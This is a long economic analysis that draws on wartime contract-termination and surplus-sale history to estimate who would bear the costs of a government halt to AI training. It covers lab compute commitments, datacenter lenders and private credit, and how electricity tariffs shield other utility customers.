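By late 1943, American officials expected thousands of manufacturers to have orders cancelled by their main customer at about the same time, before they had been paid for work in progress. Cheaper loans are little help to a manufacturer in that position. *Postlude to War*, part of an official history of the war administration, counts more than 350,000 wartime contracts between the government and some 40,000 firms. Those firms had placed many times more orders than that with their own suppliers.

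The government paid promptly for delivered goods. But when it cancelled an order, the supplier had to wait until both sides agreed on what the government owed for the unfinished work. In the meantime, the supplier's cash was tied up in parts that only the military wanted, and government-owned machines filled its factory floor. A sound company could run out of money just when it needed to buy materials and hire workers for civilian production. The *Foreword* (1944) to a *Law and Contemporary Problems* symposium reported that many people ranked contract termination as the country's most important problem after winning the war.

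### The improvised settlement of 1918

At the armistice in 1918, the War Department had about 30,000 contracts outstanding and wanted to stop 27,000 of them, which covered some $4 billion of undelivered goods. Few of the contracts allowed for cancellation, because the department had adopted a standard clause only weeks earlier. Most suppliers could have finished the work and demanded the full price for goods that were no longer needed. The department asked them to stop voluntarily, and offered to cover their costs and add a profit of up to 10 percent on work already done. Nearly all agreed. The alternative was to sue in the Court of Claims, which could take years.

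The Comptroller of the Treasury ruled that agreements worth $1.5 billion were void because officers had made them orally or by letter, or had signed without proper authority. One manufacturer had spent more than $500,000 on machinery and materials for truck frames while waiting for a formal contract, and could not recover any of it. Congress helped such firms in March 1919 with *An Act To provide relief in cases of contracts* (1919), known as the Dent Act. It let the Secretary of War pay fair claims under informal agreements but barred any payment for profits on work not done. It also required the department to check that each main contractor had paid its subcontractors, and to pay them directly if the contractor had not.

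Suppliers bore some of the losses. One clothing maker had rented and equipped a factory to sew uniforms and had no use for it after the armistice. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rejection of its claim for the money it had spent.

By October 1919, according to the newspaper report *War Department Has Emergency Contracts on Hand*, the department had settled 22,611 contracts and had 5,724 left. It eventually paid about 14 cents for each dollar of unfinished work. The economy boomed that year, so slow settlement did not cause an immediate slump. But it left some firms close to bankruptcy for months. Officials in 1943 had about ten times as many contracts to settle.

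### The machinery of 1944

In February 1944 the financier Bernard Baruch and the banker John Hancock gave the White House a report on how to end the war economy. They wanted trained teams to negotiate quick, final settlements directly with suppliers. They feared that if auditors went through every claim before the government paid it, the delay would cause a panic.

Time's *Out from Under* describes a bill Congress considered that would have guaranteed suppliers at least 90 percent of their claims within 30 days. The Contract Settlement Act, passed that July, authorized advance payments and government-guaranteed loans while suppliers waited. It also provided for settlements with subcontractors and set up an appeal board. Agencies had to remove government property within 60 days of receiving a supplier's inventory.

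The Act provided for "fair compensation", which *41 USC 106* defines for cases where the two sides could not agree. The supplier could recover the reasonable costs of the cancelled work, of settling with its subcontractors, and of the accountants and lawyers it needed to prepare the claim.

Lawyers call this kind of cancellation termination for convenience. The buyer may end the contract even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, as long as the buyer pays the supplier's costs and a profit on work already done. Jones (1977), in *Termination for Convenience Costs*, traces the government's power to negotiate such settlements to a Supreme Court case more than a century old, but finds no statute before 1944 that expressly provided for the right to cancel. The right is now so well established that courts have read it into federal contracts that omit it, according to the Congressional Research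 Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience*.

Suppose the government ordered 1,000 engines at $1,100 each. They cost $1,000 each to make, so the manufacturer expected a profit of $100,000. The government cancelled the order when 500 were finished.

| Item | Payment |
|---|---|
| 500 finished engines at the full price | $550,000 |
| Materials and wages already spent on the other 500 | $200,000 |
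| Profit on that partly finished work, at 10% | $20,000 |
| Cancelling subcontracts | $40,000 |
| Accounting and storage | $10,000 |
| Less materials the manufacturer keeps for its own use | −$30,000 |
| **Total** | **$790,000** |

The manufacturer makes a $70,000 profit but loses the further $30,000 it would have earned by finishing the job. A private customer who cancelled without cause would normally owe that $30,000 as well. The government would pay less if the manufacturer had been going to lose money on the order, because the settlement reflects the projected loss (Route Fifty, *Get rid of the termination-for-convenience clause*, 1998).

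In August 1945, the War Department cancelled 70,848 contracts. By the end of the year, the government had cancelled 303,000 contracts over the whole war, with claims of $64 billion, and had settled all but 52,000 of them. The remaining contracts were harder to settle and larger, so more than half of the money was still in dispute. Three months later, Time's *Government Box Score* reported, only 23,900 of the 177,000 contracts left to settle after Japan's surrender remained open. Agencies removed their machines within 60 days in more than 94 percent of cases.

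At the end of 1945, suppliers had only $2.5 billion of advances and loans outstanding. *Postlude to War* takes this as a sign that the system worked smoothly. It may equally mean that many firms had ended the war with plenty of cash and would have survived a slower settlement.

The government gave up some protection against overpaying in return for this speed. Its auditors could review a settlement only after it was final. The U.S. Code (1995) limits them to checking whether the payment matched the agreement and whether there were signs of fraud, so a supplier kept the money if a negotiator had been too generous.

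Planning for civilian production went less smoothly. In June 1944 Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, announced that manufacturers could build one working model of each product they planned to sell after the war and order the tools to make it. The Army objected that this would draw workers away from munitions. A review delayed part of the plan, and when Germany counterattacked that winter, officials all but stopped approving civilian production. They resumed approvals in April 1945, weeks before Germany surrendered. Factories had only a few months to prepare for peace before Japan surrendered, while the rules for paying suppliers had been in place for more than a year.

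### Tax refunds

Tax refunds offset part of the postwar losses of companies that had made money during the war. Under a 1942 law, a company that lost money could deduct the loss from its profits of the previous two years and claim back the tax. The excess-profits tax had taken up to 85.5 cents of an extra dollar of profit, so a company that lost $1 million in 1946 could recover as much as $855,000 of the tax it had paid for 1944. Congress sped up the refunds in July 1945. The refunds gave companies another reason to keep workers on while they refitted their plants.

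An AI company would get much less from the tax system after a halt. Federal law now generally lets companies deduct losses only from future profits, and the corporate tax rate is 21 percent. A $1 million loss would therefore save a company at most $210,000, and only once it made a profit, which might take a long time for a lab that has never made one.

### Selling the surplus

The government also owned surplus goods, aircraft, land and factories that had cost it some $51 billion. After the First World War, it did not start planning for its surplus until 20 days after the armistice, and favoritism and fraud followed. The Surplus Property Act of October 1944 tried to avoid a repeat by setting 20 objectives, including helping veterans and small businesses, preventing monopolies and avoiding flooding civilian markets. Roosevelt (1944), in *Statement on Signing the Surplus Property Act of 1944*,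 admitted to "considerable reluctance" about the law, which put a three-member board in charge. The board's members disagreed so often that Congress replaced them with a single administrator the following year.

The Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments' *Investigation of Surplus Property and Its Disposal* (1948) gives the results up to March 1948.

| Property | Original cost | Sale price | Recovered |
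|---|---|---|---|
| All domestic surplus sold | $20.2 billion | $5.8 billion | 29% |
| War plants sold (770) | $2.7 billion | $1.07 billion | 39% |
| War plants not yet sold (487) | $2.8 billion | – | – |
| Combat aircraft at Kingman Field, Arizona | $1.16 billion | $2.8 million | 0.2% |

The 39 percent figure for war plants overstates the overall recovery, because buyers took the most useful plants first. Three years after the war, the government had recovered only 19 percent of the cost of all the plants it had put up for sale.

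Prices depended on whether anyone else could use the property. When the government offered machine tools from an aircraft-engine plant in Lockland, Ohio, more than 100 buyers stood in line all night. At Kingman, 5,481 combat planes that had cost an average of $211,000 sold as scrap for about $507 each. The War Assets Administration, which ran the sale, had miscounted the planes and overlooked about three million gallons of aviation fuel in their tanks, which the buyer kept.

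Large industrial companies bought many of the best plants. U.S. Steel paid $47.5 million for a steelworks in Utah that had cost the government about $200 million. Reynolds and Kaiser took over government aluminum plants, which gave Alcoa, until then almost the only American producer, its first serious competitors. These sales succeeded because civilian demand for steel and aluminum was strong.

Other plants were harder to sell or lease. The world's largest magnesium plant, in Nevada, had cost about $140 million. A chemical company might have wanted it, but only with cheap electricity, which officials had still not arranged three years after the plant stopped making magnesium. Meanwhile, its upkeep cost $2.4 million a year. In Chicago, the government let the Tucker Corporation, a new car company, hold a $200 million aircraft-engine plant for about ten months without paying rent. Military planners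 also made some sales harder by requiring buyers to keep plants fit for war production.

The agencies blamed the delays on the Act's many objectives, and *Postlude to War* partly agrees, while the Senate committee blamed bad management. The missing inventories support the committee's view, but there would have been no civilian buyers for thousands of bombers even if the inventories had been perfect.

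### Who would pay after an AI halt?

The government was the buyer in 1945, so it could settle its cancelled contracts on terms it had written into law. But the main AI contracts are between private companies. A lab rents chips from a cloud company, which may lease the building from a developer that has borrowed to build it and ordered the power equipment. If a halt made the chips useless to the lab, the lab would still owe rent unless its contract or a court excused it.

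American commercial law generally protects a seller that cannot deliver goods because it is obeying a government order, so a chipmaker forbidden to ship to a customer would probably not owe damages. The customer has a weaker case for not paying, because no order forbids payment. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing, but these clauses commonly exclude payments.

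*Lloyd v. Murphy*, a 1944 California case, shows how hard it can be for a tenant to get out of a lease. A car dealer had leased a site for five years to sell new cars. A few months later the government restricted new-car sales because of the war, and the dealer moved out, even though the landlord had offered to cut the rent and let him use the site for other business. The state supreme court held that he still owed rent, because the lease had kept some value and he could have foreseen the restrictions. A lab that could still use its rented chips for inference would be in much the same position. If the labs agreed to stop without a government order, their case would be even weaker.

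Companies might instead ask the government for compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts have seldom counted a ban on an activity as a taking. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output for a year, which cost one customer a valuable contract. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government owed that customer nothing. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) is closer to a halt to AI training. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would go to more essential work. The mine owners sued, and the Court refused them compensation because the government had never taken possession of the mines.

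These cases suggest that a limit on training would probably not entitle companies to compensation, especially if they could keep serving customers. The answer is less certain for chip controls. The government would almost certainly have to pay for any chips it seized, since the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it must compensate farmers for raisins it physically takes. MIRI's plan falls between a ban on use and a seizure, because owners would keep their chips but have to move them to declared datacenters. Courts in such cases consider how much value the owner has lost and what the owner could reasonably have expected, and government lawyers might point out that the heads of four leading labs had publicly endorsed slowing down.

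Different rules apply to the AI services that the government itself buys. It can cancel most of those contracts for convenience. It can also argue that a law affecting everyone excuses its failure to perform. *What to Do If Your Federal Contract Was Wrongfully Terminated* (2025), a guide by the law firm Bradley, warns that this defense may fail when officials single out particular contracts.

Congress could compensate companies even when no court required it. The Dent Act did this for mining companies that had started producing manganese, chrome, pyrites or tungsten because wartime agencies asked them to, even if the government had never agreed to buy the ore. It covered their net losses, after subtracting the value of leftover ore and machinery, but not lost profits or speculative investments. Congress capped the total at $8.5 million.

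A similar settlement for AI would cost far more. Anthropic alone has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. At the 14 cents on the dollar that the War Department paid for unfinished work after 1918, settling those commitments would cost about $112 billion. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because a cloud company that has already bought the chips has spent most of its money, while one that has not yet ordered them has lost little.

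AI companies would also have a weaker moral claim than the miners, who had invested at the government's request. If companies expected the government to cover their costs, they would have less reason to hold back on new datacenters while a halt was under discussion. Congress could limit this by reimbursing only spending before a fixed date, as the Dent Act did by excluding spending after the armistice.

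## What would happen to datacenter projects and their lenders?

A war contractor in 1945 could bill the government for unfinished work. No similar arrangement exists for datacenters, so unless Congress stepped in, private contracts would determine who paid for projects that a halt made unprofitable. The size of the loss would depend on how far along each project was.

### Stopping a project partway

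Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the building for a 200-megawatt training campus costs $11 million a megawatt. For the equipment, he assumes that AI servers take up 70 percent of the capacity and cost $40 million a megawatt. Developers generally pay for the building before the servers, because servers need a finished building with power and cooling.

| Stage when cancelled | Already spent | Not yet spent | What the owner has left |
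|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting | Land, design and deposits | Nearly $8.2 billion | A site and perhaps a place in the queue for power |
| Building and power finished | $2.6 billion | $5.6 billion | An empty building with a grid connection |
| Chips installed | $8.2 billion | Nothing | A working datacenter |

The unspent money is not all saved, since a company that has already ordered its chips may still owe the supplier.

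Owners would have good reason to finish projects that were well advanced. A new campus has to earn enough to justify spending $8.2 billion, but once the building is up, only $5.6 billion remains to be spent. Finishing the campus makes sense unless expected earnings have fallen by more than about a third. Once the chips are installed, the owner should keep them running as long as the rent covers electricity and staff. A halt would therefore leave few completed datacenters idle, but many could earn too little to repay their cost.

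Lenders stand to lose the most from an empty building. Technology companies mostly buy the equipment with their own money, while outside lenders typically cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost of buildings and power systems, or $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion on this campus. If the buildings and power systems sold for 39 percent of their cost, as the war plants that found buyers did after 1945, the sale would raise about $1.0 billion. The owner would lose its entire investment in them, and the lenders would lose about half of their money. A site with a working grid connection might sell for far more, because many new projects are waiting for power.

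### Who has promised to pay?

Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported in July that the largest technology companies expected to spend $745 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. They have now spent most of that money, but their commitments for later years are much larger. In October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in such commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI*. The total includes $1.3 trillion for leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion for orders of equipment, energy and other things. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

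The count includes some spending unrelated to datacenters, such as content licenses. It leaves out existing debt and leases that have already started, according to 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's figures.

Leases that have not begun are easy to overlook because companies do not yet have to record them as debt. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate from early 2026 that the hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud datacenters, had committed to $970 billion of leases, $660 billion of which was not on their balance sheets. If Bloomberg's count is comparable, the amount off their balance sheets had roughly doubled by October.

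The labs have also committed to future spending. Anthropic's amended stock-offering documents list $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About half falls due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year that began on October 1, 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the company was counting on growth to pay this bill even without a halt. Its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases in June, and many can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

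Other totals for Anthropic are smaller because they include fewer kinds of contract. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. But Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity. If a halt led one of them to stop building, Anthropic would not owe rent on datacenters that never opened, and both sides might be glad to renegotiate.

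Some headline commitments are also easy to end early. Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's computing clusters could cost it $45 billion by May 2029, but InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion over the notice period.

A halt might leave Anthropic with a lot of spare computing capacity. Kahn reports that it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. That would put frontier training at 80 percent of its computing, above the range estimated earlier from its third-quarter revenue. The true share is uncertain, because another report put the whole computing bill for those months at $8.9 billion, less than Kahn's figure for research alone. At 80 percent, inference would have to grow fivefold to use all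 the chips. The cost of serving customers grew 2.35-fold in a year, and at that pace it would take almost two years to grow fivefold.

### Following the money through Hyperion

Hyperion, a two-gigawatt campus that Meta is developing in Louisiana, shows how a loss would pass from a tenant to its lenders. The project costs about $30 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the building and power alone would cost $26 billion, so Meta will probably have to buy most of the computing equipment separately.

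Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion from bondholders through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to own and borrow against one project. If the project fails, bondholders cannot simply demand repayment from Meta as they could with Meta's own bonds.

The lease protects the lenders. Meta has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, and its rent repays the bonds. At each renewal, Meta may give up all or part of the campus. The owners would then put the property up for sale, and under a residual value guarantee, Meta would pay the difference if the property sold for less than a guaranteed minimum.

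Suppose, using invented figures, that in 2033 the venture still owes $24 billion, Meta has guaranteed that amount, and the campus would sell for $10 billion. Meta would then have to cover the $14 billion shortfall.

| Meta's choice in 2033 | Payment under the guarantee | Bondholders' loss | Owners' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renews the lease | None | None | None |
| Leaves and honors the guarantee | $14 billion | None | Their whole stake |
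| Leaves and cannot pay | None | $14 billion | Their whole stake |

Most of the risk therefore remains with Meta's shareholders, even though Meta currently records neither the later leases nor the guarantee as debt. Bondholders would suffer a large loss only if Meta were in serious trouble. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds one notch below Meta's own, yet they pay 6.58 percent, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly.

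If a halt began in 2027, Meta could not withdraw until the first lease ended in 2033. The bonds might fall in price well before then, but bondholders would still be paid as long as the builders finished the campus and Meta paid its rent.

### When the tenant is weaker

Anthropic has no credit rating and a much shorter record than Meta, so its lenders wanted its suppliers' backing. In one deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a special-purpose vehicle that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, senior lenders, owed $30 billion, are repaid first if there is a loss, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees most of their money. Junior lenders, owed $4.5 billion, have no guarantee but earn 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the senior debt.

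If Anthropic stopped paying when the full debt was outstanding and the chips sold for 40 percent of that amount, the sale would raise $13.8 billion. The senior lenders would take all of that, Broadcom would owe them the remaining $16.2 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so less of it would be at risk in an early halt.

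The guarantee would be less reliable in a halt, because Broadcom sells AI chips and its business would suffer at the same time as Anthropic's. Lenders who thought they had two independent sources of repayment would find that both depended on demand for AI.

Google is even more entangled. It supplies Anthropic with chips and computing and has also invested in the company (Ramzanali, 2026, *After the AI Crash*). It also guarantees part of the rent at five datacenters that the cloud company Fluidstack leases for Anthropic's use. Developers have borrowed $15.2 billion to build them. At Lake Mariner, one of the five, Google's guarantee takes effect only when each lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the buildings.

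### CoreWeave and the lenders behind the boom

Hyperscalers could absorb large losses because they have profitable businesses outside AI, although borrowing has weakened some of them. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk in mid-2026. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, has little other income to cover losses, and in October investors began to doubt that it could repay its debts.

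Bonds that CoreWeave had sold in June at a yield of 9.675 percent were yielding about 15 percent by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Yields rise when bond prices fall, and they indicate what a company would have to pay to borrow again. Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 10 percent of the insured amount a year. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) puts the implied chance of default within five years at nearly 63 percent, double the figure a year earlier.

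That probability depends on how much lenders expect to recover. If *s* is the annual cost of insurance and *R* is the share of the debt they would get back, a simple estimate of the five-year chance of default is

1 − *e*^(−5*s*/(1 − *R*)).

With *s* at 10 percent and *R* at 50 percent, this gives a 63 percent chance. If lenders expected to recover only 20 percent, the same price would imply 46 percent. Insurers also charge extra for bearing the risk, so the true chance was probably lower.

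Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found no clear trigger for the fall but point to a bad inflation report that pushed up interest rates. No policy on AI training set off the fall. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market was acting irrationally.

CoreWeave's November results had evidence for both sides. Its customers had signed contracts worth $132.5 billion by the end of September, up from $104 billion in June. But the company owed $46.9 billion, and its quarterly operating income of $207 million covered only a quarter of its interest costs, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). CoreWeave said it would not sell more unsecured bonds from its parent company at those yields. It expected to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on a loan tied to customer contracts, about half what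 its junk bonds yielded.

Lenders evidently trusted those customers more than they trusted CoreWeave. A training halt could undermine that trust, since OpenAI is one of those customers. CoreWeave would save money by building less, but it would still have to repay the debt on what it had already built.

Private credit funds, which lend investors' money rather than bank deposits, have lent heavily to firms of this kind. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that these funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies by the end of 2025. That was almost 8 percent of all their lending, and less than half of the loans were secured. The study projected that the total would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a higher forecast from Morgan Stanley of about $800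 billion of private credit for datacenters between 2025 and 2028.

AI made up only about 5 percent of the average fund's loans, so losing half of that money would cost the fund 2.5 percent of its portfolio. The average may be misleading, because only about a fifth of funds lend to AI companies. If it includes funds with no AI loans, the funds that do lend to AI companies have about a quarter of their loans in AI and would lose about an eighth of their portfolios. Most funds do not let investors withdraw early, which makes a sudden run less likely.

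Insurers and pension funds supply much of this money, so some losses would reach retirement savings and life insurance. Insurers' total exposure is hard to estimate because they hold bonds directly as well as stakes in funds. The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure and would be in greater danger if hyperscalers stopped honoring leases than if CoreWeave failed.

Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to financial stability "moderate" in January, partly because AI investment was smaller relative to GDP than in several earlier booms. They also found that private lenders charged AI companies about the same interest rates as they charged other borrowers, while shareholders were paying prices that only exceptional profits would justify. This suggests that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating future profits.

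By the third quarter, Fitch considered an AI correction one of the biggest global credit risks, according to The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says*. Fitch still thought markets could absorb a modest pullback and that private credit was unlikely to endanger the financial system by itself. In another warning, the BIS compared the potential damage to credit markets with the 2008 financial crisis. Borrowing has grown a lot since January, so the "moderate" verdict deserves less weight now. None of these assessments covered a government halt, which would affect every borrower at once.

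### Would rents hold up or collapse?

Optimists would expect paying customers to take over the capacity the labs stopped using, because computing has been scarce and CoreWeave's contracts grew even as its bonds were falling. Pessimists would expect the labs to flood the market with spare chips, whose owners would accept any rent above running costs.

How far rents fall depends on how strongly demand responds to them. If a halt frees a share *t* of all AI computing and demand rises by *ε* percent for each 1 percent fall in rent, the new rent is roughly (1 − *t*)^(1/*ε*) times the old one.

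| Share of computing freed (*t*) | Fall in rent, *ε* = 0.5 | Fall in rent, *ε* = 1 | Fall in rent, *ε* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28% | 15% | 8% |
| 30% | 51% | 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 29% |

These falls in rents would be temporary if inference kept growing and few new chips arrived, but rents could keep falling if chip deliveries continued at the recent pace. Long contracts would protect owners for a while, but only if tenants could afford to pay well above the market price. Even a small drop in revenue could eliminate CoreWeave's operating income, which is less than 6 percent of its revenue.

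Some owners might do better under the strictest policy, a training halt with chip controls, than under a training halt alone. Limits on new chips would make existing chips scarcer and delay the better models that make them obsolete. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that supply shortages could raise the value of existing datacenters while hurting investors who are waiting for new ones to open. The scarcity argument is therefore most convincing for chips that are already running, if the halt includes chip controls. Without those controls, a sharp initial fall in rents seems more likely.

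| Group | Paced training | Training halt | Halt with chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Little change | Lower rents and some unwanted leases | Rent on buildings they cannot equip, but more valuable existing chips |
| CoreWeave and similar firms | Costlier borrowing if growth slows | Defaults likely if large customers cut back | Better rents on existing chips, stalled expansion |
| Private credit funds and insurers | Few losses | Losses on junior debt and weak tenants | Heaviest losses on unfinished or empty buildings |
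| Banks | Few losses | Losses on loans to weaker firms and funds | Further losses on construction loans |

### Should the government rescue anyone?

Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies or the financial firms that lent to them. If the government did give relief, he thinks the public should get something in return, such as shares in the companies. He wants Congress to turn stranded datacenters into a public cloud, pay for AI research that companies abandon, and expand unemployment insurance. He would also ban suppliers from buying stakes in their customers if such deals proved to have caused the crash.

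A strict rule against helping financial firms could hurt people who never invested in datacenters. Ramzanali himself describes how losses on AI could make banks lend less to unrelated businesses. In 2008 the government responded to a similar danger with trillions of dollars of loans, guarantees and purchases. Congress could limit the wider damage by protecting bank deposits and ordinary business lending, while still letting shareholders and bondholders take their losses.

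Ramzanali was also writing about a crash that investors had brought on themselves, whereas after a halt, companies could argue that the government had made sound investments fail. That argument would be strongest for projects begun before anyone proposed a halt and weakest for CoreWeave, whose lenders were already worried.

The proposed ban on suppliers' stakes would leave the guarantees from Broadcom and Google in place, because those are promises to repay debt rather than stakes. Guarantees can also spread losses from one company to another. Banning them as well would simplify the ties between companies, but labs would have to pay more to borrow.

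A public cloud would be cheap to start if lenders were selling working datacenters at a discount. It would help universities that had to give up their own chips under a plan like MIRI's. But many stranded sites might be empty buildings, and equipping them would cost far more than buying them. Renting out the public cloud's capacity cheaply would also lower the rents that private owners could charge while still trying to repay their loans.

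## What would happen to power contracts and electricity bills?

Households that share a utility with a datacenter could end up paying for lines and power plants built to serve it, even though, unlike bondholders and private credit funds, they never chose to invest in datacenters. How much they would pay after a halt depends on who built the equipment and what the datacenter company promised in return.

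### How a datacenter gets its power

A datacenter developer first asks the local utility for a grid connection. The utility studies whether its wires can carry the load, and the two sign an agreement on what to build and who pays. The datacenter's operator then buys service under a tariff, a schedule of prices and conditions approved by a state regulator. Many technology companies also sign power purchase agreements, long-term contracts to buy electricity from a particular plant or supplier. Some build their own plants on site.

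| Arrangement | Who builds in advance | Who pays if the demand never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection agreement | The utility builds substations and lines | The datacenter pays for equipment that only it uses, and other customers usually share the rest |
| Utility tariff | The utility builds lines and, in some states, power plants | The datacenter pays any minimum charges, then other customers pay |
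| Power purchase agreement | The plant's owner | The buyer, or the plant's owner if the buyer goes bankrupt |
| On-site plant | The developer or an energy company | The developer, its lenders or the energy company |

A utility normally recovers the cost of a power line from its customers over several decades, along with a profit. If a large customer leaves, the regulator usually spreads the remaining cost over everyone else. But in much of the area served by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., independent companies own most of the power plants and bear their own losses. In Virginia and Louisiana, utilities own many of the plants, so households are more exposed to those losses.

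### Protections for other customers

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, has one of the best-known tariffs for large datacenters. Its *Data Center Tariff* took effect in July 2025 and covers new projects of 25 megawatts or more. A datacenter can take up to four years to build up its demand and must then stay for eight more. It pays for at least 85 percent of its contracted capacity, even if it uses none. Unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must also post collateral equal to half of its minimum charges for the whole contract. A customer that cancels before its connection is ready, or delays by more than a year, must repay everything the utility spent on the connection.

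The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) reports that AEP Ohio's queue shrank from 30,000 megawatts to 5,642 once these terms required developers to make binding commitments. A halt would therefore cancel far less real demand than the queues in other states suggest.

When Ohio's utility regulator ordered the tariff, its chair said it would safeguard other customers (PUCO, 2025). The state's manufacturers' association disagreed. Its article *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites testimony from the association's expert that the tariff could create billions of dollars in new costs for customers. Guaranteed payments do make it safer for a utility to build more, and utilities earn a profit on what they build. But without the guarantees, other customers would bear more of the cost if a datacenter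 left.

Other states have adopted or proposed similar rules, as the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission describes.

| Utility or state | Contract length | Minimum charge | Cost of leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | Up to 12 years | 85% of contracted capacity | Minimum charges for the rest of the contract |
| Dominion, Virginia (from 2027) | 14 years | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | Minimum charges for the rest of the contract, unless another customer takes the capacity |
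| Xcel, Colorado (principles for a future tariff) | At least 15 years | Not yet set | 75% of the customer's planned needs for the rest of 15 years |
| Oregon (state law) | At least 10 years | Set by the regulator | Set by the regulator or contract |
| Pennsylvania (model proposed in 2025) | At least 5 years | 80% of contracted capacity | Depends on the final tariff |

Dominion's minimum charge for generation matters because the company owns power plants as well as wires. Dominion will also ask for collateral of $1.5 million a megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt customer, though good credit can reduce that by up to 70 percent. Pacific Gas and Electric in California instead collects the cost of connection equipment upfront and plans to refund it only if the demand appears.

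Most of these rules protect households only from the newest datacenters. AEP Ohio has so far exempted datacenters it was already serving, and Dominion's contract terms apply only to customers that sign and start service from January 2027. If a halt came tomorrow, many of the customers that cut back would be on older, looser contracts.

Texas regulators dropped a proposed nonrefundable fee in September and extended the deadlines for using reserved capacity, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). The fee would have been $50,000 a megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). Applicants now pay a flat $100,000 to start a study. A project can fall two years behind schedule before its utility must report the capacity as unused, and the utility then returns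 any collateral left after unpaid bills. After a halt, a stalled developer could therefore keep other customers waiting for capacity that nobody was using.

Texas has also paused new datacenter connections while it audits a queue of 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. A proposed rule would make large customers start paying for transmission as soon as capacity is available. Regulators expected to finish it by December, according to btw.media.

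Federal protections are not yet in effect. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, told six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for customers of 50 megawatts or more. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) explains that FERC wants these customers to commit money toward grid upgrades, so that others do not pay if the demand falls short. The operators filed their proposals on November 16, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

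FERC has less control over retail service, which states regulate. In October it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. For now, a household's protection depends mainly on its state and its utility.

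### A one-gigawatt customer leaves after four years

Suppose a datacenter contracts with AEP Ohio for 1 gigawatt, builds up its demand over four years and shuts at the end of the fourth. Assume that AEP Ohio charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of billed demand. A full year's minimum charge is then

0.85 × 1,000,000 × $10 × 12 = $102 million.

The charge is lower during the first four years, when the contracted capacity rises from 500 to 900 megawatts.

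At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, power infrastructure for a gigawatt costs about $2 billion. Assume that the datacenter paid for half of it, including its own substation, and that AEP Ohio spent the other $1 billion on shared lines, which it writes off evenly over 40 years.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Minimum charges paid in years 1–4 | 291 |
| Minimum charges still owed for years 5–12 | 816 |
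| Collateral posted at signing | 553 |
| Cost of shared lines not written off after year 4 | 900 |
| Cost of shared lines not written off after year 12 | 700 |

The tariff's exit option would not save this customer anything. The customer cannot use it until five years after the build-up ends, and must then pay three years of minimum charges, which adds up to the same eight years of payments.

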